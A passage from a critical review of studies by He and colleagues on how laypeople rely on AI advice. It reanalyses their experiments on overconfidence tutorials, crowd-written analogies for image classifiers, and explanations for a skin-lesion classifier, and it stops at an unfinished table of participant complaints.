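The researchers' other explanation is that the analogy made the system's errors more vivid. People remember getting wet after a forecast of sunshine. Someone who thinks of this may feel that following the system is risky and forget that relying on their own judgement is riskier. One participant wrote that the analogy had helped them decide whether to follow the advice completely, since even experts can't always predict the weather.

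This could explain a difference between the groups, but the evidence for it is a few comments. If it were right, people who saw an analogy should have switched to the system's answer less often and trusted the system less. They didn't switch significantly less often, and their trust didn't fall. Only 3 of the 32 people who praised the analogy said that it had improved their sense of the risk, and He and colleagues didn't separately measure how risky participants thought the advice was.

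The study also had no objective test of understanding. He and colleagues conclude that a poor grasp of the percentage was not why people failed to rely on the system properly. Their evidence is that some people called the percentage clear and that those who knew the source felt they understood the system better. They acknowledge that they can't say whether this feeling reflected real understanding.

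A proper test of understanding could have compared the analogies with a simpler aid, such as a frequency. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), on how to describe the risks and benefits of AI to the public, cites evidence that people with low numeracy understand risks better as frequencies, such as "3 out of 10", than as percentages. A statement like "right in 15 cases out of 20" doesn't require knowledge of French trains or evoke opinions about vaccines.

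### A tutorial for people who overrate themselves

The loan results led members of the same team to suspect the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it, so they ran an experiment to look for this overconfidence directly. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes both projects, describes this sequence. The experiment was published in April 2023, six months before the loan study, which cites it as support.

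In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people multiple-choice questions in logical reasoning. In one question, a physician argues that a country must have fewer ulcers because its doctors prescribe less ulcer medicine, and participants choose which of four statements would most strengthen the argument. Participants answered six questions in the two-stage format, then four more, then another six. In each set of six, the AI was right four times. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right.

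For half of the participants, the four questions in the middle served as a tutorial that showed the correct answers and explained why any wrong choices were wrong. The AI gave wrong advice on two of the four, so these participants also saw that it could make mistakes. The other half answered the same questions without feedback. Within each half, some participants also saw highlights on the parts of the text that had counted most in the AI's reasoning, but these had no significant effect.

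In the first set, 101 people overestimated their score. They switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged their score correctly. Their RAIR was much lower (0.27 versus 0.58), and they got 45% of the questions right, compared with 61%. These results fit the overconfidence explanation, but the way the researchers defined the groups makes them weaker evidence than they seem.

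Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right. One follows the AI's advice and gets four. The other ignores it and gets two, and counts as overestimating only because they didn't follow the advice. An overestimate can therefore be a result of low reliance rather than its cause. Participants also estimated their final score after seeing the advice, whereas the explanation of the loan study depends on how good people think they are without the AI.

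The tutorial seemed to improve people's judgement of themselves. Among the 87 tutorial participants whose first estimate had been wrong, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions. The effect on their decisions depended on the direction of the original error:

| Measure | Overestimated: before | After | Underestimated: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
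| RAIR | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| RSR | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.30 |

RAIR and RSR both rose among the 50 people who had overestimated themselves. This is consistent with better judgement, but none of the improvements met the study's strict threshold for significance (p < 0.0125). The 37 people who had underestimated themselves got significantly worse on all three measures. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju suggest that these people began to trust themselves too much because the tutorial showed them that they were better than they had thought and that the AI made mistakes. They conclude that such tutorials should be more personalised.

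Luck may explain much of this pattern, because each set had only six questions. People who underestimated themselves had mostly scored very well on the first set, partly by luck, so they were likely to do worse on the second whatever happened in between. By the same reasoning, people who overestimated themselves were likely to improve. The two groups' scores did move towards each other, ending at 55% and 51%, close to the average of 57% for everyone over both sets.

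The researchers compared these people only with their own earlier results. Comparing them with others who had misjudged themselves in the same way but received no feedback would show how much of the change came from the tutorial. When they compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant effect on any measure in the final set. They attribute this to gains in one group cancelling losses in the other, but a tutorial with little effect on anyone would produce the same result.

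### From an average to a single case

Suppose that a participant in the loan study understood the percentage perfectly and had no illusions about their own skill. What should they have done when the system disagreed with them? The answer depends on two numbers, the system's chance of being right, *a*, and the participant's own chance, *q*. There are only two possible decisions, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that it is the system is

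*a*(1 − *q*) / [*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q*].

The first term, *a*(1 − *q*), is the chance that the system is right and the person wrong, and (1 − *a*)*q* is the chance of the reverse. The results below are for *a* = 75%.

| The person's own chance of being right | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 20% (hard cases in the pilot) | 92% |
| 43% (all cases in the pilot) | 80% |
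| 68% (easy cases in the pilot) | 59% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% (invented example) | 25% |

On these figures, someone with the skill of the average pilot participant should have switched to the system's answer every time, even on the easy cases. They would have got seven of the ten loans right, well above the actual average of about five. But they would also have followed the system in all three cases where it was wrong, because the percentage doesn't show which cases those are. Their RAIR would have been a perfect 1 and their RSR 0.

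To do better than the system, people would need to recognise when they are more than 75% likely to be right. That is difficult. He and colleagues cite research by Green and Chen in which people judging risks couldn't evaluate their own accuracy.

People do seem to use accuracy when they think about individual predictions. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), laypeople rated their trust in each of fifteen predictions and estimated how accurate each one was. The two ratings were closely correlated (0.87), though this may be partly because people answered both questions at the same time. But if trust follows estimated accuracy this closely, the estimate needs to be right for the case at hand.

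A confidence score, the system's own estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right, gives people this kind of information. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), whose work He and colleagues summarise, found that people switched more often to predictions with high scores than to those with low scores or none. An average accuracy can't produce such selective reliance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes, however, that the scores helped people calibrate their trust but weren't enough to improve the decisions that people and the AI made together. The same review describes another experiment in which confidence scores had little effect on trust, while stated and observed accuracy had more.

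Laypeople also find confidence scores harder to interpret than a percentage of correct answers. He and colleagues therefore suggest using analogies to explain these scores and other measures that vary from case to case, so that the analogy could change with each piece of advice.

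## Asking crowd workers to write analogies for an image classifier

Changing the analogy with each piece of advice requires many analogies, some for strong evidence and some for weak. In the paper that introduced the unicorn's horn, He and colleagues tried to collect them by paying members of the public to write them. He, Balayn and colleagues (2024) republished the study in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* and added an experiment that used some of the analogies to explain advice on skin cancer.

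The workers had to understand what they were explaining, so the researchers chose two image classifiers with everyday subjects. One predicts whether food is high in calories, defined as more than 30% fat. The other recognises six types of room, such as bathrooms and conference rooms. Workers saw the predicted label and a photograph with objects marked, such as chocolate and ice cream. They decided how strongly those objects supported the label, then thought of an everyday pair of things related in the same way.

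### Six templates and a list of hints

Workers chose one of six sentence templates and filled each blank with up to five words. The researchers supplied an example of each:

| Type of evidence | Template | Claim about the food | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Definite sign of | Mayonnaise shows that food is high in calories | A trunk shows that an animal is an elephant |
| Positive | Typically associated with | Chocolate usually goes with high-calorie food | Printers usually go with offices, but homes have them too |
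| Inconclusive | Insufficient | Bread occurs in both kinds of food | A chair could be in a living room or a bedroom |
| Inconclusive | Irrelevant | A plate says nothing about calories | A stone doesn't help you recognise a continent |
| Negative | Seldom found at | High-calorie food seldom contains carrots | Cats are seldom in water |
| Negative | Contradicts | A vegetable salad rules out high-calorie food | There is no water in electrical appliances |

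Only the first two templates support the label. The other four can show a user that the evidence for the label is weak or counts against it, as with the model that predicted "dog" from the grass. Even researchers find it hard to come up with good comparisons for any of them. One comparison pairs kettles with washing machines, since both are electrical appliances with water in them.

In a pilot, seven people each wrote twelve analogies, six per classifier. After the first few, they slowed down and began to reuse the same concepts. Some also reused words from one classifier's examples in their analogies for the other. The researchers therefore halved the number of analogies per person and gave each worker only one classifier. They also added a button that showed a list of thirteen everyday domains, including weather, sports and clothes.

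The software rejected repeated analogies and any concept that appeared in the task description or among the possible labels. The instructions also ruled out analogies from the classifier's own domain, so a worker explaining a room couldn't write about furniture.

In the main study, 50 workers wrote analogies for the food classifier and 50 for the room classifier. Each worker wrote six, for a total of 600, and earned £1.35 for an estimated nine minutes of work. This allowed a minute and a half per analogy, including the time to look at the photograph and choose a template.

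### How many of the analogies were true

Five experts from the researchers' own department, all with at least basic knowledge of machine learning, rated 294 of the analogies. All five rated the same 29, and each of the other 265 went to a single expert, for a total of 410 ratings. The experts skipped analogies that broke the rule about the classifier's own domain, which left 358 valid ratings.

In 198 of these, the expert judged the everyday comparison true as written. In another 49, it would be true if its two terms were swapped. Together these make 247, or 69% of the valid ratings, though only 55% were true without editing. He et al. report a higher figure of 79.7%, which matches 247 of the 310 ratings in which the expert judged the sentence grammatical. The 69% figure is the better measure of how much of the crowd's work is usable because it also counts the ungrammatical sentences.

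Swapping the terms doesn't always fix an analogy. The experts' manual uses the sentence "The pink feather is definitely a sign of flamingo", which is false because other birds have pink feathers too. After the swap, a flamingo is a sure sign of pink feathers. This is true, but it goes from the whole bird to a part, while the room classifier's prediction that it should explain goes from a part (a towel) to the whole (a bathroom).

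A more serious gap is that none of the experts' questions directly covered whether the worker had judged the evidence in the photograph correctly. Among the published examples, one worker called a fireplace a definite sign of a bedroom, another called it insufficient, and a third wrote that bedrooms seldom have one. Anyone who believed the first worker would trust the prediction for a bad reason, even if the analogy was apt. The researchers in the skin cancer experiment avoided this problem by taking the strength of the evidence from the model.

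### Familiar things that don't match

He and colleagues based nine dimensions of quality on theories of analogy and their own expectations of a good explanation. The averages below are out of 5 and include only ratings where the rater judged the comparison true, with or without a swap. The last column shows how closely each score was related to helpfulness (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one).

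| Dimension | What the experts judged | Result | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | How well they knew the things in the comparison | 4.19 | 0.31 |
| Simplicity | Whether others would find it easy to understand | 4.11 | 0.47 |
| Transferability | How well it would work in other contexts | 3.52 | 0.45 |
| Helpfulness | How far it helped them understand the claim about the photograph | 3.23 | |
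| Relational similarity | How similar the two relations were | 3.01 | 0.37 |
| Structural correspondence | How well the properties of the things lined up | 2.66 | 0.19 |
| Misunderstanding | Whether it had more than one interpretation | 53 of 358 | |
| Syntactic correctness | Whether it was grammatical | 310 of 358 | |
| Factual correctness | Whether it was true | 247 of 358 | |

Workers easily thought of familiar things but had trouble finding things related in the right way. The hints probably helped with familiarity, since the domains workers used most (animals, places and weather) were all on the list. The templates should have helped with relational similarity, because they use much the same words for both halves of the explanation. But the same words can describe different relations. One worker compared nuts, supposedly "seldom found in" high-calorie food, to fire hydrants, which one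 can't find in boats. Food can contain nuts as an ingredient, but a boat wouldn't contain a hydrant in that sense, and this analogy scored 1 for relational similarity.

Research on memory suggests why matching relations are hard to think of. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) models remembering in two stages. A quick search picks out memories with similar content, and a slower stage then compares their structure. A memory with the right structure but different content may never get past the first stage. The crowd workers had to avoid the classifier's own domain, where similar content would be easiest to find.

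The published examples with the highest scores support the same conclusion. The room classifier had used a medical monitor as a definite sign of a hospital room. One worker compared this to a doctor as a sign of surgery, which scored 5 for relational similarity. Another compared it to an echocardiogram as a sign of a pulse oximeter, which scored 5 for structural correspondence. Both comparisons stay within medicine, which is too close to the target to be of much use to a patient who doesn't know the field.

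People may be better at writing analogies than the study suggests. Blanchette and Dunbar (2000), in *How analogies are generated*, note that laboratory participants rely mostly on superficial similarity, while people in real settings base their analogies on deep structure. Trench, Tavernini and colleagues, in *Accessing Distant Analogs Over Superficial Matches*, suggest that some laboratory results may overstate the influence of superficial similarity, because the superficial matches also shared structure. The crowd workers also had ninety seconds and no particular reader in mind, unlike a teacher explaining something to a pupil.

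The wording of the question may also partly explain the low score for structural correspondence. Experts had to align the "properties" of the things compared, but in Gentner's theory only relations count. A horn and a gland have almost no properties in common. An expert who took the question literally would have marked down even a good analogy, which might explain why this score had the weakest link with helpfulness.

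### What predicted helpfulness

All five correlations with helpfulness were statistically significant, and He and colleagues conclude that analogies with high scores on these dimensions are more likely to help. But the same expert gave all the scores for an analogy in one sitting. An expert who liked the analogy, or who scored generously, would tend to score it high on everything, which would produce positive correlations even if familiarity or simplicity contributed nothing to helpfulness.

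The experts also had little need of help. One analogy, which scored 5 for helpfulness, explained that bedrooms seldom have fireplaces by saying that dogs are seldom in a fish tank. The experts already knew this about bedrooms, so they could judge only whether the comparison would help someone who didn't. He and colleagues accept that analogies may add effort and confusion when a task is simple and involves only everyday concepts, which was true of both tasks here.

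Analogies for rooms scored significantly higher on relational similarity than analogies for food but were not rated significantly more helpful, which seems to count against the idea that relational similarity makes analogies helpful. He and colleagues think workers found it easier to write analogies for rooms because the relation between furniture and a room is obvious, whereas it is hard to say how a food relates to a calorie level except that the two go together. They conclude that improving an analogy on a single dimension doesn't necessarily improve understanding.

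The study was too small to support that conclusion. The test statistic implies that the two tasks differed by about half a point in relational similarity. Relational similarity had a correlation of 0.37 with helpfulness, so one would expect the room analogies to score only about a fifth of a point higher for helpfulness. Helpfulness scores varied so much (standard deviation 1.42) that chance could easily hide or produce a difference of that size among 247 ratings.

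### The lemon and the hair

To illustrate how much the experts disagreed, He and colleagues chose an analogy about a lemon. It stated that lemon is "seldom found in high calorie food", and that this is similar to how having hair is "irrelevant for recognising a human". All five experts considered it true, grammatical and open to only one interpretation. Their other scores ranged from 1 to 5:

| Rater | Familiarity | Simplicity | Transferability | Helpfulness | Relational similarity | Structural correspondence |
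|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Expert 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers asked the experts to explain their scores. Expert 3 saw a parallel because all food has calories, not just lemons, and most humans have hair, not just one person. Expert 2 saw no parallel, because people have hair but lemons are not high in calories, yet still gave the analogy 5 for helpfulness. Expert 4 hadn't really understood the point of the analogy.

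He and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the experts' attitudes, their interpretations and how abstractly they thought. But the analogy is also faulty, because its halves come from different templates. "Seldom found" means that lemon counts against the label, while "irrelevant" means that hair counts neither way. These are different relations in the researchers' scheme, so a low score for relational similarity is correct. The analogy is therefore a poor example of how the same explanation suits one person and not another.

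Expert 5's score of 2 for familiarity is even harder to explain by personal experience, because anyone who works at a university is familiar with hair and humans. Expert 5 may have understood the question differently, or may have been strict, as He and colleagues suggest.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases in which raters agree can be misleading. Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 words in which about 200 belong to a rare category. If two people marked sets of 200 with no words in common, they would still agree on about 98% of the words in the text.

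He and colleagues therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is how much people differ when they rate the same item. The expected disagreement is how much they would differ if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items at random. Alpha is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when the observed and expected disagreement are equal.

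The experts agreed most on grammar (alpha = 0.64), followed by whether an analogy had several interpretations (0.35) and whether it was true (0.22). Agreement was lower on relational similarity (0.17), structural correspondence (0.15), helpfulness and simplicity (both 0.14), transferability (0.11) and familiarity (0.03). These figures come from only 22 analogies, because the experts had ruled out 7 of the 29 they shared. The researchers merged the five-point scales into three levels before calculating alpha.

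The figure for familiarity looks the worst, but it may be the least informative. Checco, Roitero and colleagues show in *Let's Agree to Disagree* that alpha can be 0 when people agree on 99 items out of 100. Suppose two raters both answer "yes" to 99 items and split on the last. Only one of their 200 answers is "no", so pairing the answers at random would also produce one disagreement in 100 pairs. The observed and expected disagreement are equal, so alpha is 0. The familiarity scores averaged 4.19, so most experts probably agreed that most of the analogies used familiar things.

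This explanation doesn't apply to helpfulness, because those scores were spread across the whole scale. But the experts' manual may have distorted the figure for helpfulness. Under its rules, any false analogy scored 1 for helpfulness and transferability, so two experts could differ by four points on helpfulness because they disagreed about whether an analogy was true.

### From disagreement to personalisation

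He and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a sign that the quality of an analogy depends on people's experience of the world, which differs. They conclude that no everyday comparison suits everyone and that designers should adapt analogies to what each user believes. They draw on earlier work that treats disagreement between raters as information. For example, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) developed measures in *CrowdTruth 2.0* to interpret such disagreement, which can arise because material is ambiguous or because people see it differently.

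Some of the analogies seem to depend on where the reader has lived. One worker wrote that you can find wigs in both pantomimes and courtrooms, which makes sense to someone who knows British theatre and barristers. Another wrote that you can't find bargains in Harrods, the London department store, which scored 1 for familiarity.

But disagreement can also be noise. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes consistent differences in how people apply a standard, such as those between liberals and conservatives judging the tone of a political text, from errors caused by inattention, fatigue or ambiguous instructions. Each of the five experts spent about two and a half hours on 82 analogies and nine questions, so fatigue may well explain some of their disagreement.

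Even consistent differences don't always call for personalisation. In the invented example below, Ana and Ben rate analogies A and B for helpfulness, and again a few months later.

| Reason they disagree | Person | A, first time | B, first time | A, second time | B, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is stricter | Ana | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| | Ben | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Different analogies suit them | Ana | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
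| | Ben | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Noise | Ana | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Ben | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If Ben is just stricter, a designer should show both of them analogy A. If the scores are noise, the designer can't tell from the first ratings which analogy suits whom. Showing them different analogies makes sense only if each person keeps preferring a different one.

Researchers could check for differences in strictness using the ratings that He, Balayn and colleagues (2025) published in their *Analogy-based explanation evaluation dataset for HCOMP 2022 paper*. If the experts agree much better once each person's average is subtracted from their scores, strictness explains much of the disagreement. To identify noise, researchers would need the same people to rate the same analogies again. Such checks are rare. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics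 papers, of which only 56 reported how consistent raters were with themselves.

The results of this check have varied. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar pairs of texts were. Alpha between raters was only 0.33 to 0.61, depending on the question, but when people saw a pair again, they gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases and were never more than one point off. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's ratings of images correlated at 0.79 with their own ratings from five months earlier and at about 0.67 with other people's. Some of the disagreement in the 2022 study was noise, but some reflected lasting differences between people.

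*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found the opposite. Three people rated how subjective texts were, and on a subset of 250 texts their scores were almost unrelated. When two of them rated these texts again, their second scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores. Anyone who had tailored texts to the first ratings would have been responding to differences between raters that soon shrank. The five experts' ratings of analogies could be like either case.

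Repeat ratings can't reveal an unclear question, because someone who misunderstands "familiar" may misunderstand it the same way every time. Researchers would have to reword the question, or ask people what they took it to mean, and see whether agreement improves. Asking people to justify their scores is less reliable. In *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy* (Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999), people rated how well pairs of stories matched. According to the summary in *Skimming the surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004), those who wrote down their reasons gave higher ratings to every type of pair and distinguished less well between superficial and structural matches. This may be because superficial features are easier to put into words. The experts' comments on the lemon may favour superficial features for the same reason.

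Even if people have lasting preferences for different analogies, a designer would still need to predict them, and a user's nationality or age might not be enough. *Who and What?* (2026), which analysed how people label texts, suggests that much of the variation comes from individual reactions to particular items, rather than from the characteristics of the people or the items alone. If the same is true of analogies, a system would have to learn how each user reacts to specific comparisons, which takes more effort than asking for their nationality or age.

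The study by He and colleagues didn't measure anyone's background or show anyone an analogy chosen for them, and its five raters were AI researchers from one department. A direct test would give some laypeople analogies suited to their own knowledge and others analogies suited to someone else's. If personalisation works, the first group should understand the evidence better, regardless of how helpful they rate the analogies.

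## Adding everyday analogies to a skin cancer detector

He and colleagues then tested whether the crowd's analogies help people make decisions. They showed some of these analogies to laypeople who were judging, with an AI system's advice, whether marks on the skin were cancer. Most participants knew little about the subject, so analogies had room to improve their understanding. Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that analogies would improve people's understanding of the system, make their reliance on it more appropriate and reduce their mental effort. They also predicted that people would decide faster if they could call up an analogy only when they wanted one. The results supported none of these four predictions.

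Participants looked at 14 images of pigmented skin lesions and decided whether each was benign or malignant. As in the loan study, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. They earned £2, plus £0.10 for each correct decision. The researchers picked two images from each of the seven lesion categories in HAM10000, a public dataset. The AI was right on 10 of the 14 images (71%), whereas the error rates in the paper imply that it was right on about 91% of the 2,003 images from which the researchers chose. It still did better than the 17 laypeople in a pilot, who got 59% right working alone.

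The researchers recruited 486 people for the main study and kept the 280 who passed every attention check and answered every question. Of these, 166 reported no experience with or knowledge of skin cancer.

### From an image to a sentence

The AI was a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, a design that Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) to make existing image classifiers easier to understand. An ordinary classifier turns an image into a long list of numbers and makes its prediction from them, but nobody can easily tell what the numbers stand for. A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction from a short list of features that people have names for. "Post-hoc" means that researchers add this step to a classifier that is already trained.

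For skin lesions, the list contains eight signs that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-whitish veil or irregular streaks. The model learns them from a second dataset, Derm7pt, whose images are labelled for these signs. To learn irregular streaks, it takes the classifier's numbers for 50 images with such streaks and 50 without, and finds the direction in which the two groups differ. The further a new image lies in that direction, the higher its score for irregular streaks. A linear model then uses a weighted sum of the eight scores to predict whether the lesion is benign or malignant. Given one malignant and one benign lesion, this version ranks the malignant one higher about 95% of the time, compared with about 96% for the original classifier.

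Each sign's contribution to the prediction is its weight times its score:

*s* = *w* × *c*

A positive contribution is evidence that the lesion is malignant, and a negative one is evidence that it is benign. He and colleagues called a contribution "strong" evidence if its size was at least 0.5 and "moderate" evidence if it was between 0.1 and 0.5, and they left out anything smaller. Suppose that irregular streaks have a weight of 0.8 and that an image without them scores −0.9 (both numbers are invented). The contribution is 0.8 × −0.9 = −0.72, so their absence is strong evidence that the lesion is benign.

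### Five versions of the same evidence

The study had five groups of 53 to 62 people. All of them saw the AI's answer, but with different explanations. The table shows what each group saw when the model found no irregular streaks, a result the researchers called "Streaks - type 1".

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Concept | The absence of type 1 streaks is strong evidence |
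| Importance in words | Type 1 streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy, so their absence supports benign |
| Analogy | The same sentence, followed by the comparison that a beak is a definite sign of a bird |
| Analogy on demand | The same sentence, with a "Clarify" button that brought up the comparison |

For moderate evidence, the wording changed to "typically associated with", and the analogy might be that fish are typically found in oceans but can also live in rivers. Each image came with four to seven pieces of evidence.

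The researchers replaced words like "irregular" and "atypical" with "type 1" and "type 2" because the original names would have hinted at the answer. The numbers didn't reveal it, since type 1 streaks were a sign of a malignant lesion and type 1 dots were a sign of a benign one. Everyone who received explanations began with an overview that had a picture of each sign, and they could reopen it while they worked.

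The analogies came from the collection that crowd workers had written about food and rooms. The researchers picked 37 by hand from those the experts had judged true, grammatical and simple. For each piece of evidence, the software chose an analogy at random from those with the right template.

### A gain that disappeared with the analogy

| Group | Accuracy | Switch fraction | Accuracy after initial disagreement | RAIR | RSR |
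|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Concept | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Importance in words | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Analogy | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Analogy on demand | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

People who read the importance of each sign in words corrected their mistakes most often. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 70% of the time, significantly more often than the groups given no explanation, the bare concept or the analogy. The analogy group read the same sentences with a comparison after each one, but switched only 54% of the time, about as often as the group with no explanation.

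The difference is small in practice. On average, participants were wrong and the AI was right in only about 4.4 of the 14 cases, so raising RAIR from 0.54 to 0.70 corrects less than one extra decision per participant. Overall accuracy hardly varied between the groups (p = 0.703), and every group did worse than the AI alone.

He and colleagues conclude that the sentence without an analogy reduced under-reliance but may have led to over-reliance, because that group's RSR was only 0.35. The evidence for over-reliance is weak. RSR did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.187), and it was even lower, at 0.32, among people who saw no explanation. RSR is also a very rough measure here. On average, a participant was right when the AI was wrong in only about 1.6 cases, so one decision could change a person's RSR completely.

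For the same reason, the higher RAIR doesn't prove that the sentence improved people's judgement. The AI was right in about 73% of the cases where people initially disagreed with it, so anyone who switches to its answer more often will usually do better in those cases. The group that read the importance in words switched most often. If its members had only become more willing to follow the AI, their RSR should have fallen, but the study's RSR estimates were too imprecise to detect a modest fall.

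In their summary of the findings, He and colleagues credit the "Concept" group with the best reliance, but this seems to be a slip. In the detailed results, the group that read the importance in words did best. The abstract matches those results, describing the successful explanation as the analogy's target sentence on its own.

People in all the groups tended to follow the AI's advice, even when it was wrong. On the ten images where the AI was right, the share of correct answers rose from 56% before the advice to 80% after it. On the four where it was wrong, the share fell from 40% to 22%, while people became more confident in their answers. As in the loan study, people who generally tend to trust automated systems had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR.

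The researchers chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *f* = 0.25, where *f* is the spread of the group averages divided by the spread within groups. If one group differs from four identical ones, this is a difference of about 0.63 standard deviations. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.11, so an analogy would have had to change people's scores by about one image in 14 for the study to have that chance of detecting it. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm.

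### A test that analogies couldn't help with

To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants at the end which of the eight signs go with malignant lesions (five do) and which go with benign ones (three do). They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of chosen signs that were correct with the share of correct signs that were chosen, and has a maximum of 1. The average was 0.56 for the analogy group, and averages across all groups ranged from 0.52 for analogies on demand to 0.58 for importance in words. The differences were not significant (p = 0.616).

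All of these scores are poor. Someone who ticked signs at random would average about 0.49, and someone who ticked all eight signs in both lists would score 0.69, which is higher than any group's average. People learned almost nothing from the fourteen images about which signs were dangerous, whichever explanation they read.

An analogy could hardly have changed this. To a layperson, the link between type 1 streaks and cancer is arbitrary, as is the lack of one for type 1 dots. People could learn this from the sentence before the comparison, but a comparison with beaks and birds wouldn't help them remember it. At most, the comparison conveys how much a sign should count, and the test had no question about that. A fairer test would have had people judge which of two pieces of evidence was stronger, or how good the AI's reasons were for a particular image.

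### Effort and time

Participants rated their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire whose scales ran from −7 (very low) to 7 (very high) in this study.

| Group | Average workload | Mental demand | Total time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −2.25 | −0.02 | 462 |
| Concept | −1.42 | 2.05 | 548 |
| Importance in words | −0.88 | 2.62 | 575 |
| Analogy | −1.07 | 2.13 | 574 |
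| Analogy on demand | −0.98 | 2.95 | 658 |

Participants spent significantly more effort and time with every kind of explanation than with none. The analogy seems to have added no burden, since the group that read it worked as fast as the group that read the same sentences without it. He and colleagues count this in favour of analogies, but a less favourable interpretation is possible.

With at least four pieces of evidence per image, each participant in the analogy group saw at least 56 comparisons. If most were about as long as the thirteen-word one about the beak, reading them all would take about three minutes at an ordinary 240 words per minute. But the group finished a second sooner on average. People's times varied a lot, but an extra three minutes should still have been visible in groups of this size. Many participants probably skimmed or skipped the comparisons. They also saw some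 more than once, because there were only 37 comparisons for at least 56 places.

The people who could ask for an analogy should have been the fastest, according to the researchers' prediction, but they were the slowest.

### Analogies on demand

Only 13 of the 53 people who always saw analogies found them helpful (24.5%), compared with 32 of the 62 who could ask for them (51.6%). He and colleagues therefore consider analogies on demand a promising design. They point out that the people who could ask for analogies also had a higher RAIR and RSR than those who always saw them.

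Neither of those differences was significant, however, and people with the button did no better than people who read the same sentences without one, so the button may have made analogies less annoying without making them more useful. The paper also doesn't report how often people pressed it, which makes it hard to know what their ratings refer to. Someone who opened two analogies out of curiosity may have judged them more kindly than someone who had to scroll past sixty.

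A button also works only if people know when they need help. Bill thought his theory of the thermostat was "pretty simple", so he would have had no reason to press one.

People who found the analogies more helpful also trusted the system more, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.37 across four trust scales, but their helpfulness ratings were not significantly related to any measure of reliance. Ratings of the explanations in general, which 62% of the people who received them found helpful, were not significantly related to reliance either. A designer who chose among the five versions by asking users for their opinions would therefore learn something about users' trust in the system, but little about how the versions affect their decisions.

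### Why the comparison with a beak added so little

The wording of the explanations suggests several reasons for the failure that He and colleagues don't discuss or mention only briefly.

The most obvious explanation is that the beak analogy was redundant. Participants had already read that type 1 streaks are "definitely a sign" of malignancy before they saw it. They could infer from the analogy only that the sign is strong, which they already knew from the familiar word "definitely". The analogies in the loan study were redundant in the same way.

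The analogies also carried less information than the model's own numbers. Contributions of 0.5 and 3 would both count as strong and get the same template. The software then picked an analogy at random, so if one seemed more convincing than another, that was due to chance, not the evidence. The researchers had also selected the analogies for being true and simple, without requiring a high score for relational similarity or helpfulness.

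"Definitely" may be far too strong for the evidence it describes. If the model turns its total into a probability with the usual logistic function, a contribution of 0.5 multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 1.65. That would raise a 50% chance of malignancy to 62%, which is much lower than the chance that an animal with a beak is a bird.

The comparison is even more misleading because the example also depends on a sign being absent. Even if streaks prove that a lesion is malignant, their absence proves little unless most malignant lesions have them. The beak analogy obscures this because all birds have beaks, so an animal without one can't be a bird. A reader who applies the analogy carefully could conclude that a lesion without type 1 streaks can't be cancer.

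The comparison also could not help people notice when the AI was wrong, because the explanation then gave reasons for the wrong answer in the same confident words. One way to catch such an error is to check the image for the streaks, but people need to know what streaks look like. Comparing their appearance to something familiar, such as the rays in a child's drawing of the sun (an invented example), might have helped, but the study's analogies compared only the strength of evidence.

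This explains why people who saw analogies did no better than people who read the sentence alone, but not why they did worse. The extra text may have made the useful part harder to notice, and two participants complained of too much information. Alternatively, the group that read the importance in words may, by chance, have been unusually willing to follow the AI. None of the registered predictions was that this group would do best, so its result needs to be replicated. He, Balayn and colleagues have published the study's code and data, so other researchers could also check whether the analogy group switched less often as they saw more analogies.

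### What participants complained about

People who didn't find the analogies helpful gave their reasons. The published percentages for each reason match a group of 70, the number of people in the two analogy groups who had not rated the analogies as helpful.

| Complaint | People |
|---|---|
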